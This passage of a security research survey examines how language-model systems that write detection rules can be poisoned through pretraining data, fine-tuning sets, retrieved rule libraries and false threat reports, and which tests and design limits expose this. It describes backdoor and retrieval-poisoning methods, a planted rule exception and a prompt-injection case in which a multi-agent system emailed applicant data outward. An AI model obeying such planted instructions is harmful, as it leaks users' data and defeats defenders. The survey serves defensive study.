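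The planted command was also the same every time, but a rule-writing model produces a different rule for each sample. The closest equivalent would be a fixed exception that the model adds to its rules whenever it sees the trigger. Hu and colleagues did not test anything like this, and they left open whether an attacker could implant behaviour that adapts to the situation.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for text posted in public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they scanned. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived when the pages were converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those survivors passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a success rate of 0.13%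 per page. At that rate, an attacker who wanted to plant 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of which have no comments. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so their estimate may not fully account for spam protection.

They also trained models on comments that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the comments made up 0.1% of the training text, a model with 1.3 billion parameters chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean data, the difference fell to 2.6 points. Smaller models kept more of the bias, whereas Hu and colleagues' attack worked better on larger models. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning can correct a general preference but rarely changes the response to an unusual trigger. An attacker who wanted models to treat a certain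 program as harmless would be trying to create something more like a general preference.

### Examples used in fine-tuning

Attackers need fewer poisoned examples to compromise fine-tuning, but they usually have less access to the data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a set of 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, created a backdoor whose trigger worked more than 90% of the time. A later round of training on clean examples of which of two answers people preferred deactivated the backdoor.

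Some rule-writing models are trained on public rules. *Sigma-Hunter* made 7,663 examples from 3,635 rules in SigmaHQ, the official Sigma repository, then used 6,130 for fine-tuning and the rest for validation and testing. Its automatic checks removed rules with formatting errors or missing fields, but a well-formed rule with a harmful exception could pass. The main obstacle for an attacker would be the repository's maintainers, who decide which rules to accept. Each rule contributed about 1.7 training examples on average, so an attacker would need about 53 bad rules to get 90 examples into the training set. This comparison is rough, because learning when to refuse a request is very different from learning to write rules.

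Undoing the poisoning would take relatively little work. The developers recorded which rule each example came from, and their training method adjusted only 0.6% of the parameters in the smaller model. If they discovered a bad rule, they could delete its examples and repeat the fine-tuning.

### Documents retrieved for each new rule

Researchers call it retrieval-augmented generation when a system looks up material and gives it to a model along with the question. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues showed how to attack such a system by adding documents to its library. A planted document has to meet two conditions:

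- **Retrieval.** The system converts the question and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the few documents most similar to the question. The planted document has to be among them.
- **Generation.** Once the model reads the document, it has to give the attacker's answer.

A copy of the question would probably be retrieved, but it wouldn't supply the false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each document from two parts, one to resemble the question and the other to supply the false answer. They added five documents per question to a library of nearly 2.7 million, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. So few documents can be enough because the model receives only the documents the system retrieves, and if the system retrieves five, the attacker may have written all of them.

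*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that needs only one poisoned document per question. However, Fang, Liu and colleagues tested 13 attacks in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) and found them much less effective on expanded versions of the standard datasets. More elaborate retrieval systems, including agents, were still vulnerable.

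Experiments with code are closer to rule writing, because the model uses a retrieved example as a pattern for its own work. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) reports that, in one set-up with a single planted example, about 48% of the generated code was vulnerable. That figure includes the vulnerable code that models write even without an attack. Poisoning barely changed the code's measured similarity to a reference answer, so checking that similarity would not have exposed the attack.

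**Defences.** *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) has the model answer repeatedly, leaving out a different document each time, and scores each document by how much its removal changes the answer. Combined with a retriever trained to rank poisoned text lower, this scoring reduced the attack's success rate to zero in every test. Scoring five documents takes six runs of the model instead of one. The method might work less well on a rule library, because if three retrieved rules contained the same bad exception, removing any one of them would change the answer little.

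Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested another kind of detector, which uses the retrieval scores. It caught 59 of 60 bad answers when there was one planted passage, but none when there were five and they dominated the results. Dahal and Xiong also instructed the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, but the number of answers endorsing the false claim rose from 35 to 61 on one set of 100 questions with one planted passage each. TrustRAG, which filters passages and tries to resolve conflicts between them, reduced the number to 11. In a review of 40 answers that had changed, they found that TrustRAG had prevented 16 successful attacks but caused six new ones.

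*GuardRAG* (2026) describes a defence that examines retrieved documents as a group, which might reveal planted rules that resemble one another. But public rule collections already contain huge numbers of copies, so similarity alone would be weak evidence of an attack. *ProGRank* (2026) notes that attackers who adapt can weaken many defences. It also notes that some systems trace a bad answer back to the planted text so the operator can delete it.

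### How one bad rule could spread

AutoSigma, the rule writer presented in *From Threat Intelligence to Detection*, downloads the latest SigmaHQ rules each time it runs. It indexes new rules without human involvement and uses the closest matches as templates. Its developers assume that this reference material is correct. If a bad rule got past SigmaHQ's maintainers, it could influence AutoSigma's next run. A correction would arrive just as quickly, but it would not change rules that AutoSigma had already written from the bad one.

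Other systems draw on their owners' rules. The system that Bertiger and colleagues evaluated searches Sublime Security's existing rules before it drafts a new one. Outsiders cannot add rules directly to a private library, but they could use a decoy or false report to get the company to accept a bad rule.

Suppose a false report claims that `ledgersync.exe`, the accounting program's updater, makes backup copies of Chrome's password file. A rule writer adds an exception for it:

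```
detection:
  theft:
    Image|endswith: '\powershell.exe'
    CommandLine|contains: '\Default\Login Data'
  updater:
    ParentImage|endswith: '\ledgersync.exe'
  condition: theft and not updater
```

The defender accepts the rule because it detects the current malware and causes no false alarms. Later, the model writes a rule for malware that steals passwords from Firefox. It retrieves the Chrome rule as the closest example and copies its exception for `ledgersync.exe`. The next time, it finds two rules with the same exception, so the exception looks like standard practice. Malware with that name could evade all of these rules, and deleting the first rule would not fix the others.

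This chain of events is an inference, since no published experiment appears to have tested it with detection rules. To illustrate how quickly it could happen, suppose a library holds 20 related rules, one of which has the bad exception. For each new rule, the model retrieves five at random and, if the bad rule is among them, copies the exception half the time. The next rule then has a 12.5% chance of containing the exception. If each new rule joins the library, the chance that at least one of the next ten contains it is 66%. Real systems retrieve by similarity, so the risk would be higher for rules about attacks similar to the one the bad rule covers, and lower for others.

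Experiments on agents that store their own work support parts of this inference. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), Xiong, Lin and colleagues found that when a stored task closely resembled the current one, agents tended to produce output similar to the stored output, including any errors in it. An agent that answered questions about medical records was right 13.0% of the time when it stored all its work and 38.9% when it stored only correct work. The difference was much smaller for an agent that classified network attacks (60.0% against 63.3%). These errors were accidental, and an attacker could choose more damaging ones.

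Using a language model to clean up the library may not help. The network agent's accuracy was 60.7% when it used a language model's judgments to decide which records to store. Accuracy fell to 53.1% when it also used those judgments to delete records that had led to poor results.

Errors can also return without being copied directly. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how a faulty lesson can influence an agent's actions, and how the agent can later derive the same lesson from its record of those actions. Their evidence is a statistical association, which does not prove that this happened. In rule writing, a bad exception could suppress alerts about `ledgersync.exe`, and a model might later take the lack of alerts as evidence that the program was safe.

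Wang and colleagues propose storing records of what happened, deriving new guidance from them for each task, and discarding that guidance afterwards. This method produced the best results in most of their tests, which involved household, shopping and science tasks. A model that writes detection rules could similarly retrieve old attack samples instead of old rules, though it would lose the benefit of good rules written by experts.

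*GRIDAI* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches by storing each rule with a representative attack sample. When the system revises a rule to cover a new variant, the revised rule must match both the stored sample and the new one. This prevents a misclassified sample from ruining an existing rule. It should also help when attackers drop a red herring from later samples, because a rule that requires the missing feature cannot match the new sample. But the check would not reveal the exception for `ledgersync.exe` unless one of the two samples used that name.

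## Which tests of a finished rule expose manipulation?

A defender can test a finished rule without knowing whether anyone tampered with the evidence behind it. The usual tests check whether the rule loads, catches attacks and ignores harmless material. They are fairly good at exposing rules that would block popular software, but poor at exposing rules that depend on decoys. If a decoy appears in every known sample and in no harmless file, a rule based on it scores very well, but it will miss new samples once the attacker leaves the decoy out.

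### Does the rule load?

A syntax test loads the rule into the security software and reports any errors. It would catch the gibberish that Souly and colleagues trained models to produce after a trigger. It catches almost no other manipulation, because a rule that relies on a decoy or a false domain is still valid code.

Valid syntax is weak evidence of a rule's quality even when nobody is trying to manipulate the model. In *Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists assessed network rules written by language models. The rules were syntactically correct, but the specialists considered them only partly deployable. Many were not specific enough, and the logic was faulty in 12% of cases. The researchers also reviewed 11 papers on systems that write such rules, and most of the systems had no dedicated syntax check.

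A checker can also have faults. On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike caused widespread crashes on Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crashes partly to a validator that checked for 21 inputs when the software supplied only 20. No test had covered a rule that looked for a specific value in the 21st input.

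### Does it catch the malware it came from?

The next test is to run the rule on the sample it is meant to detect, which can expose a false report. In the password-stealer example, the report falsely named `ledgersync.exe` as the program that started PowerShell, so a rule that required this name would not match a recording of the real malware. The test would also expose a prompt injection that led the model to describe something absent from the sample. Systems that work from reports alone can't use this test because they have no sample.

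An attacker passes this test by putting the decoy in the sample. Rules can also pass by matching something incidental. For 95 of 1,296 recordings, RuleAutoPilot produced valid rules that missed every flow the expert-written rules flagged. Some of those rules may have found a different but genuine sign of the malware. But Rehman and colleagues point out that a match shows only that the rule describes something in the recording, not that the matching traffic was malicious. Adding this test also raised the false-positive rate on benign recordings from 0.091% to 0.128%, perhaps because some repairs made rules broader. The later test on harmless traffic removed most of these false positives.

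*Aray* (Valente, Júnior and colleagues, 2026) shows that a file can match a YARA rule without behaving like the malware the rule was written to detect. Its program reads a rule and builds a matching file, and it succeeded for 406 of 416 public rules. The files are meant to let defenders check that their scanners, quarantine and alerts work without storing live malware. These files can't show whether the rule itself is sound, because the program would build any decoys in the rule into the file too.

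### Does it catch samples the writer never saw?

Testing a rule on withheld samples shows whether it depends on a quirk of one file. It can also expose a decoy that only some copies of the malware contain. If 98% of copies contain the decoy, the test has a 67% chance of missing it with 20 samples and a 13% chance with 100. If every copy contains it, more samples don't help.

How the defender divides the samples matters as much as their number. In the earlier example of a flooded collection, 951 of 1,000 files were one variant or its mutants. A random split would put some of those files in the set shown to the model and some in the withheld set, so about 95% of the withheld samples would share whatever decoys the model had seen. Keeping each group of similar files in a single set would prevent this, as long as the grouping program recognises the mutants as similar.

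Another check is to run the rule on unrelated malware. When Rehman and colleagues ran RuleAutoPilot's rules on other malware families, the rules fired 9% of the time, compared with 7% for the experts' rules. But only 38% of the alerts from RuleAutoPilot's rules were on flows that the expert rules also flagged. A rule that fires on many unrelated families may be matching a trait of the sandbox or of Windows, but it may also be matching a tool that several criminal groups use. The result therefore justifies examining the rule more closely, but isn't enough to reject it.

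### Does it catch later variants?

Red herrings work because later versions of the malware leave them out, so the most relevant test of a rule is to run it on later versions. Saul and colleagues tested their rules on malware from the 12 months after September 2019. Each month, the version of their system that refers uncertain cases to Gemini missed 3% to 7% of malware from families it had already seen and 5% to 26% from new families.

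Those results show how well the rules detected malware that had changed in ordinary ways. The malware's developers were not responding to the rules, which Saul and colleagues generated years later. An attacker who expects a test on recent variants can keep every decoy in place until the rule goes live, as in the dropped red herring attack on Polygraph. Saul and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them. The attacker can therefore test the next version against the defender's rules before releasing it.

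A defender could create variants of an attack instead of waiting for them to appear. *GenTI* (2026) describes a system that runs each candidate network rule on representative variants of the attack and discards candidates that miss important ones. This test exposes a decoy only if the program that makes the variants removes or changes the decoy. If the decoy is an unused error message, and the program re-encodes the malicious code but copies the message, every variant would still contain the decoy.

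### Removing parts of the rule

Ablation means removing one part of a rule, running the rule again and measuring what changes. This example assumes that the earlier YARA rule for an invented password stealer requires all five of its strings, three of which are decoys and two of which the malware needs. The table shows how many samples the rule catches after various removals in two collections of 100 malware samples, one where every sample has the decoys and one where 20 samples come from a later version without them.

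| Removed from the rule | All 100 samples have the decoys | 20 samples lack the decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 80 |
| One decoy | 100 | 80 |
| One necessary string | 100 | 80 |
| All three decoys | 100 | 100 |

Ablation reveals nothing on the first collection because every sample contains all five strings, so the rule catches every sample no matter which strings the defender removes. The second collection can expose the decoys, but not if the defender removes strings one at a time. The attacker dropped all three decoys together, so any decoy left in the rule still blocks the match.

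Testing every combination of strings is easy with five strings, which form 31 combinations. With 20 strings, the most that yarGen puts in a rule by default, there are more than a million. It is quicker to list which of the rule's strings are missing from each sample it failed to detect. In this example, all 20 missed samples would lack the same three strings, so the defender could remove those from the rule and test again. The second test has to include harmless files because the remaining strings may be too common to identify malware on their own.

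If a rule needs only one of its strings to match, removing a string can lower the number of detections but not raise it. A string whose removal has no effect is redundant for the samples tested, but it could be either a decoy or a necessary string. If the rule requires three of five strings, the defender also has to vary the threshold.

When no sample lacks the decoy, a defender may be able to make one by editing the malware. For example, the defender could overwrite a mutex name and run the result in a sandbox to see whether the program can still steal passwords. If it can, the attacker can do without that name too. Wressnegger and colleagues used a similar method, altering malware piece by piece, but they were testing what a scanner's signature needed, not whether the attack still worked. Malware that checks itself for changes and stops running if it finds any would defeat this test, because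 every string would appear necessary.

Ablation is more useful for finding a planted exception, such as the one that excused `ledgersync.exe` from a rule about stolen Chrome passwords. An exception is supposed to prevent false alarms, so the defender can remove it and run the rule on ordinary logs from computers that use the accounting program. If no new alerts appear, the exception has no visible benefit and the defender can leave it out. A planted exception would pass this test only if the real accounting program behaved as the false report claimed.

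The same approach could help with rules that are too narrow even though nobody manipulated them. ADÉ, Sublime Security's system for writing rules that detect malicious email, produced a rule for attacks that hide scripts in an attached message. One condition required the attachment to contain the recipient's email address. Attackers may often include the address, but nothing in the rule shows that they have to. Running the rule with and without that condition would show how many attacks the condition excluded and how many false alarms it prevented. Bertiger and colleagues, who published the rule, do not report making this comparison.

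### Does it ignore harmless material?

A test on a benign corpus can expose a rule that relies on strings from a popular library, a legitimate domain that the model copied from a false report, or an allergy attack. It cannot expose a red herring. An invented string appears in no harmless file, so requiring it makes the rule more likely to pass.

The size of the corpus limits what the test can find. Suppose a string occurs in 1 of every 100,000 harmless files, and the defender tests a rule for it on 100,000 files drawn independently. The chance that none of them contains the string is

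$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

Suppose a rule wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 clean files. It would still pass a test on 100,000 randomly chosen clean files about 37% of the time, and would cause about 1,000 false matches across 100 million clean files. The defender would need to test about 300,000 files to have a 95% chance of finding the problem.

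Files in real collections are rarely independent draws, because programs come with many files that resemble one another. Suppose one program in 100,000 has the string in all of its files, and the corpus holds 1,000 programs with 100 files each. The string is as common as before, and the corpus still has 100,000 files, but the test now misses the string 99% of the time.

Many tests of machine-written rules use much smaller collections. RuleAutoPilot drew its benign test recordings from a pool of 981. Even if a test used the whole pool, a rule that fired on one harmless recording in 1,000 would pass 37% of the time. Errors also add up across a large set of rules. Saul and colleagues' 8,648 rules had each passed a test on 7,006 benign files, but together they flagged 1.6% of later benign files. If no two rules flagged the same file, the rules would need to average only one false match each per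 540,000 files to produce that result. A test on 7,006 files would almost never detect such a rare error in a single rule.

All these calculations assume that harmless files match at random, but an attacker can choose a target that the corpus is unlikely to contain. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* describes a fairly typical corpus of system files from fresh Windows installations and popular programs from legitimate download sites. This is sensible for estimating ordinary errors, but an attacker could guess the contents and target specialised software that only hospitals or a few factories use. If the corpus contains no copy of that software, the rule passes every time rather than 37% of the time, even if another million popular files are added. The attacker can also target content that does not exist yet, as in Chung and Mok's attack on future web pages.

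Even without an attacker, a defender can weaken the test by using the same corpus to write rules and to test them. A generator that discards every string in its benign database will produce rules that pass a test on that database, even if they match benign data elsewhere. Repeated repairs have a similar effect because the model learns from each failure what to avoid in that collection. Rehman and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using one subset of their benign recordings to check rules during repair and another to measure false positives. But both subsets came from the 981 recordings they had used to build their filter for background traffic.

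Repeating the test as new software appears would catch some attacks on future content, particularly if developers supply their programs before release. A defender could also test the rule on specialised programs that its staff or customers use. Defenders can take both measures without knowing what an attacker plans to target, but they need to get the right files in time.

### Trial deployment

A defender can also run a new rule on live systems with blocking turned off, so that a match produces only an alert. This tests the rule on local software that no public corpus contains and limits the damage from a false match during the trial. Microsoft calls this audit mode, and its *Troubleshoot attack surface reduction rules* recommends it for testing a rule that blocks something it should not.

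An attacker can get a bad rule past a trial if the harmless content it flags appears only after the trial ends. Ordinary working patterns sometimes make this happen. If staff run a program at random times, about once every 30 days on average, a seven-day trial will miss it 79% of the time. The trial will almost certainly miss a program that runs only at the end of the tax year. A trial is even less useful against a rule that depends on decoys. Such a rule produces no false alarms, and when it misses an attack, the result looks the same as if there had been no attack, unless another security tool detects the intrusion.

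Deploying a rule in alert-only mode can limit the damage if the rule misfires. On 13 January 2023, a routine but faulty update to Microsoft Defender changed the behaviour of a rule meant to stop Office documents from calling certain Windows functions. According to Woodgate (2023), in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, the rule began matching and deleting harmless files, mainly the shortcuts people use to open programs. Customers who had not set the rule to block were unaffected.

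The fault came from new detection logic in a rule that customers were already using, so a trial before the update would not have revealed it. A customer who tested the rule in December and then turned on blocking could still have lost shortcuts in January. Each change to the logic therefore needs its own trial, even if the rule's name and settings stay the same.

Microsoft released a corrected version of the faulty logic, which stopped the false matches but did not restore the deleted shortcuts. Customers had to follow separate instructions to recreate them. Rollback works better if the rule quarantines files, because the defender can recover them, but it cannot undo a theft that happened because a rule failed to fire.

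Staged deployment releases an update to a small group of computers before the rest. In the earlier calculation, a rule caused 1,000 false matches across 100 million files. If the first stage covered a random 1% of those files, the defender would expect about ten false matches and almost certainly see at least one, which would be enough warning if someone investigated before the next stage. But if all 1,000 files belonged to one company that the attacker had targeted, a first stage covering a random 1% of customers would probably include none of them. A company that supplies rules to many customers would do better to choose early groups from different industries than to choose them at random.

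CrowdStrike says it released its 2024 update partly because earlier updates of the same type had worked and because it trusted its validator. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) records that the company afterwards added further stages and acceptance checks. An attacker could exploit trust based on earlier successes by supplying samples that lead to several good rules and then one that leads to a bad rule.

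### How researchers have evaluated machine-written rules

Bertiger and colleagues made the most direct comparison with human work. They removed one expert-written rule at a time from ADÉ's reference material, gave ADÉ a single malicious email that the missing rule would have caught, and had it write a replacement. They ran both rules on about 45,000 emails that people had submitted to Sublime Security over 14 days. The paper lists 18 expert rules and gives results for 11. The table shows four of those and the total, which counts an email more than once if several rules matched it.

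| Type of email | Expert rule: malicious / harmless matches | ADÉ's rule: malicious / harmless matches |
|---|---|---|
| PDF asking the reader to phone a fraudster | 756 / 9 | 31 / 0 |
| Business fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557 / 1 | 35 / 0 |
| Fake voicemail notice | 304 / 40 | 6 / 0 |
| Impersonation of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange | 33 / 2 | 116 / 16 |
| All 11 rules | 3,345 / 66 | 740 / 16 |

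ADÉ's rules found less than a quarter as many malicious emails as the experts' rules did. Precision was nearly the same, at 97.9% for ADÉ and 98.1% for the experts, and all 16 of ADÉ's false positives came from the Coinbase rule. Bertiger and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to ADÉ, because it had one email to work from and the experts had many.

Missed attacks do not lower a rule's score, which is the average of its precision and the share of its matches that are malicious emails no other rule caught. ADÉ's voicemail rule therefore scored higher than the expert's (0.917 against 0.826), even though it caught 6 malicious emails and the expert's caught 304. An attacker who filled one malicious email with distinctive decoys could lead a model to write a rule that matches only that campaign but still scores very well.

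According to Sublime Security's documentation, its ADÉ system tests each new rule on the customer's real email. The customer can then approve the rule or let ADÉ activate any rule that meets a chosen level of precision. That requirement should stop many rules that would block ordinary mail, but a rule that depends on decoys could easily meet it.

Other evaluations could also reward a manipulated rule. Chakraborty and colleagues' benchmark tests detection directly by running each model's query on logs of staged attacks. But a second language model, GPT-5-Mini, grades the accompanying Sigma rule by reading it, with three-quarters of that grade for specificity and the rest for syntax. A decoy could raise the grade by making the rule look more specific. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* compares the logic of generated rules with that of reference rules for the same reports. AutoSigma scored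 83.0% for full agreement, and an earlier system scored 74.0%. If a report were false and the reference rule followed it, a wrong rule could get full marks.

None of these evaluations gave a model evidence designed to mislead it. Chakraborty and colleagues used 37 reports and detection references from Microsoft, Datadog, Palo Alto Networks and Splunk, all established security publishers. Bertiger and colleagues used real malicious emails, but the senders meant to fool recipients, not a rule writer. Saul and colleagues used real malware without adding decoys, and Rehman and colleagues excluded attackers who adapt to their system.

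In one test, Rehman and colleagues gave RuleAutoPilot recordings of 191 benign programs instead of malware to see whether it would write rules for them anyway. The filter for background traffic removed everything from 126 of the recordings. The model wrote a rule for only one of the other 65, and that rule flagged an outdated version of an encryption protocol. This suggests that the system does not treat everything it receives as malicious. But unlike the fake flows in an allergy attack, these programs were not designed to look suspicious.

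## Which limits on evidence and authority reduce the risk?

By the time defenders test a finished rule, the attacker's material has already shaped it. Defenders can also limit what evidence a rule may use and what the system that writes it may do without permission. Some worm researchers worked on limiting evidence in the 2000s, and limiting the system's authority has become more pressing now that language models can run tools.

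### Alerts that prove an attack works

*Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2005) describes a way for computers to warn one another about new worms without trusting one another. A computer that detects a worm sends out a self-certifying alert. The alert contains the worm's messages, names the program they attack and identifies the bytes that give the worm control. Any computer with the same program can check the alert by repeating the attack in a sandbox.

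The alert for Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software, was 457 bytes long. It recorded that the bytes at position 97 of the worm's message would become the address of the next code to run. The receiving computer replaces those bytes with the address of a harmless function of its own, then sends the message to a copy of SQL Server in a virtual machine. If the function runs, the message can take over the server. If it doesn't run within a time limit, the computer discards the alert. The check took 10 milliseconds for Slammer and 75 for the Code Red worm.

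To pass this check, an attacker must supply a working attack. Perdisci's fake flows would fail it, as would the page requests that Chung and Mok used to mislead Autograph.

After a successful check, the computer replays the attack and builds the filter from every test that the program applies to the message before the program loses control. For Slammer, the filter required a first byte of 4, followed by nonzero bytes up to the overwritten address. A decoy string among those bytes would not affect the filter, because the server checks only that they are not zero as it copies them. The filter for Code Red was less general, and a worm could evade it by shifting part of the message.

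Vigilante uses a broad filter and a stricter one that has no false positives. It drops messages that match both and sends those that match only the broad filter to a slower monitor, so an error in the broad filter can delay harmless traffic but does not block it. In simulations where one in 1,000 vulnerable computers ran a detector, the Slammer worm infected less than 5% of the vulnerable computers, even when infected machines flooded the network with fake alerts.

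### Signatures that describe the flaw

Brumley, Newsome and colleagues, in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, developed a related approach in 2006. Their signatures describe the inputs that trigger a flaw, whatever else the attacker puts in the message. Let *T*(*P*, *x*) be the sequence of instructions that program *P* runs when it receives input *x*, and let *c* be a condition that defines unsafe behaviour, such as writing past the end of a buffer. The signature should match exactly the inputs in

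$$L_{P,c} = \{x : T(P,x) \text{ satisfies } c\}.$$

In general, a signature must be a full program to match every attack and no harmless input, and such a program may never finish running. Brumley and colleagues therefore used simpler signatures and chose to miss some attacks rather than block harmless inputs.

One of their tests used ATPhttpd, the web server from Newsome and colleagues' red-herring experiment. The flaw appears when a requested file name is longer than 677 characters. From one exploit, the program took little more than a second to produce this signature:

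```
[g|G][e|E][t|T][ ]/.{423}//.{3}/.{386}
```

Each dot stands for any character, so nearly all the padding can vary. Most of the red herrings in the earlier experiment would probably never have entered such a signature. However, the signature also requires three slashes at fixed positions, which are not needed to exploit the flaw. The slashes fit the text `//bin/sh`, the path of a command shell, so they probably come from the code that this exploit carried.

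An exploit that encoded that path differently would seem to evade the signature, although Brumley and colleagues wrote that it would catch every variant. The signature included slashes because the server tests file names for them, and the analysis covered only the route that one exploit took through those tests. An attacker could therefore still use slashes as red herrings. Analysing more routes would solve this, but the prototype could not do this for ATPhttpd because some functions were too large. Caballero, Liang and colleagues later observed that small variations in an exploit could often evade generated signatures, and built a tool to cover more routes.

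False positives were less of a problem. A signature for a flaw in BIND, a widely used domain-name server, matched none of 1,000,000 requests recorded at a busy server.

Both approaches need a flaw in a program, and Brumley and colleagues' also needs a formal definition of that flaw. They could help systems like RuleXploit, which starts from exploit code. But some attacks exploit no software flaw, so they have no faulty instruction to replay. For example, a user may open a fake invoice and run a password stealer, or an intruder may log in with a stolen password and uninstall Windows Defender with an administrator's command. Phishing emails and malicious packages often don't exploit a flaw either.

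### Tying each condition to behaviour

A system built around a language model could still use the same principle. For every condition in a draft rule, it could require a recording of the malware doing what the condition describes and a test of whether the attack works without that behavior. The table shows these two checks applied to conditions from the earlier password-stealer examples.

| Condition | Seen in a recording? | Does the theft fail without it? | Decision |
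|---|---|---|---|
| `ledgersync.exe` starts PowerShell | No | Not tested | Remove |
| The malware creates a mutex called `KestrelLock77` | Yes | No | Do not require |
| The malware reads Chrome's password file | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| The malware contacts `gate.example.net` | Yes | Yes, in this version | Put in a separate rule |

The model would propose the conditions, and ordinary software would run the checks. One option is taint analysis, which Vigilante uses to follow data from the network. A malware sandbox could use it to follow the contents of Chrome's password file and confirm that they leave the computer. This would link the third condition to the theft more firmly than a model's reading of the code could.

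The comparison with Vigilante does not hold for password stealers, because a stealer's author decides what the program needs in order to work. Slammer's author could not change the flaw in SQL Server, so every version of the worm had to include whatever was needed to exploit it. A stealer's author could have the program compute a decryption key from the name of its mutex, so that the theft fails whenever a defender changes the name. The name would then pass both checks, but the author could use a different one in the next version.

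Rules should rely as far as possible on things the attacker can't control, such as the location of the file where Chrome keeps its passwords. But backup programs read that file too. To distinguish malware from backup programs, a rule may have to link several events, for example a program reading the file and then sending data to an unfamiliar server.

### Provenance and limits on each source

A defender who has only a threat report has nothing to replay and must judge the report partly by its source. *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023) describes a system that attaches provenance, a record of where evidence came from and who handled it, to facts extracted from malware reports. The record includes the web address, publisher, author, country, source type, date and a trust score. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018) proposes a reputation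 engine that checks the credibility of information before it enters a collection. *CLIProv* (2025) suggests training detection models on fake reports as well, so that they learn to reject them.

There is very little evidence on how well trust scores stop false reports. In Jia and colleagues' test with one domain, the scores stopped the model from repeating a false claim from a planted blog post. But the model then answered only that it did not know, which would not lead a rule writer to block the domain.

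Scores also have weaknesses. An attacker could earn a good score by publishing accurate reports for months. A new researcher would start with a poor score, even with an important discovery to report. Scores would not have helped with Olympic Destroyer, because the false evidence was in the malware and reputable analysts reported it honestly.

Provenance records are probably more useful for tracing claims than for judging them. If every rule lists the reports, samples and older rules behind it, a defender who discovers that the report about `ledgersync.exe` was false can find every rule that copied the exception. The records can also show that three reports are all based on one blog post.

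Vigilante limits how many alerts a computer will check from each neighbour in the network. To stop one attacker from evading this limit by posing as many neighbours, it requires every computer to have a certificate from a central authority, which also assigns the computer's identity at random. Costa and colleagues simulated a flood of fake alerts without the rate limit, so their results do not show how much it helps.

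A similar limit could protect a collection of malware samples. In the earlier example, someone added 950 mutants of one file to a collection of 50 real variants. If the defender accepted at most ten samples from each contributor, and the real variants came from enough different people, the collection would hold 60 files, including the copied variant and ten of its mutants. The chance that three files picked at random would all come from that group of 11 would fall from 86% to about 0.5%. But an attacker with 95 accounts could still upload all 950 mutants, so the limit depends on how well the defender checks who is behind each account.

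**Corroboration.** A defender can require several sources to agree before blocking a domain. Suppose three analysts work independently, and each lists a malicious domain 80% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time, as in the earlier calculation. The table shows how often a domain would be blocked. In the last column, an attacker controls one of the three sources and uses it to list a harmless domain.

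| Sources that must agree | Malicious domain, honest sources | Harmless domain, honest sources | Harmless domain, one hostile source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.2% | 27.1% | 100% |
| Two | 89.6% | 2.8% | 19% |
| Three | 51.2% | 0.1% | 1% |

Requiring two sources to agree removes most of the attacker's advantage but misses a moderate number of malicious domains. Requiring all three to agree would miss almost half of all malicious domains. If a hostile source withheld its agreement to protect the attacker's own domain, the two-source rule would block that domain only 64% of the time.

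These figures depend on the sources being independent, and the first report of a new attack may be the only one for days. In the meantime, a defender could let an indicator from a single source raise an alert but require a second kind of evidence, such as a recording of the malware, before blocking.

### Separating reading from acting

Limits on evidence will sometimes fail, and a malicious sample may then mislead the model that reads it. A second safeguard is to prevent that model from deploying rules, deleting files or using other sensitive tools.

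Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, study one such design, called CaMeL, which uses two models. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted material, and writes a short program that sets out which tools to use. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no access to those tools. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of which values came from untrusted sources. For a rule writer, the program might look like this:

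```
sample = load_sample(upload_id)
rule = quarantined_model("Draft a detection rule", sample)
results = run_tests(rule)
send_to_review(rule, results)
```

The planning model writes these lines before anything opens the sample. A prompt injection in the sample can change the contents of `rule`, but it cannot add a fifth line that deploys the rule or deletes evidence. Researchers call this control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can still influence a choice that the program already contains. For example, if the last line deployed any rule that passed the tests, an attacker would only need a bad rule that passed.

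CaMeL can fail when one protected agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each using CaMeL with GPT-5.2, and asked it to summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents followed their programs, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and added a line that sent the email.

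The same could happen if one agent read threat reports and asked another, in ordinary prose, to update the defender's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues mention FORGE, an existing system that passes work between five agents for tasks including detection engineering. They also proved that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, protecting each agent separately never guarantees control-flow integrity for a hierarchy of agents with an untrusted data source.

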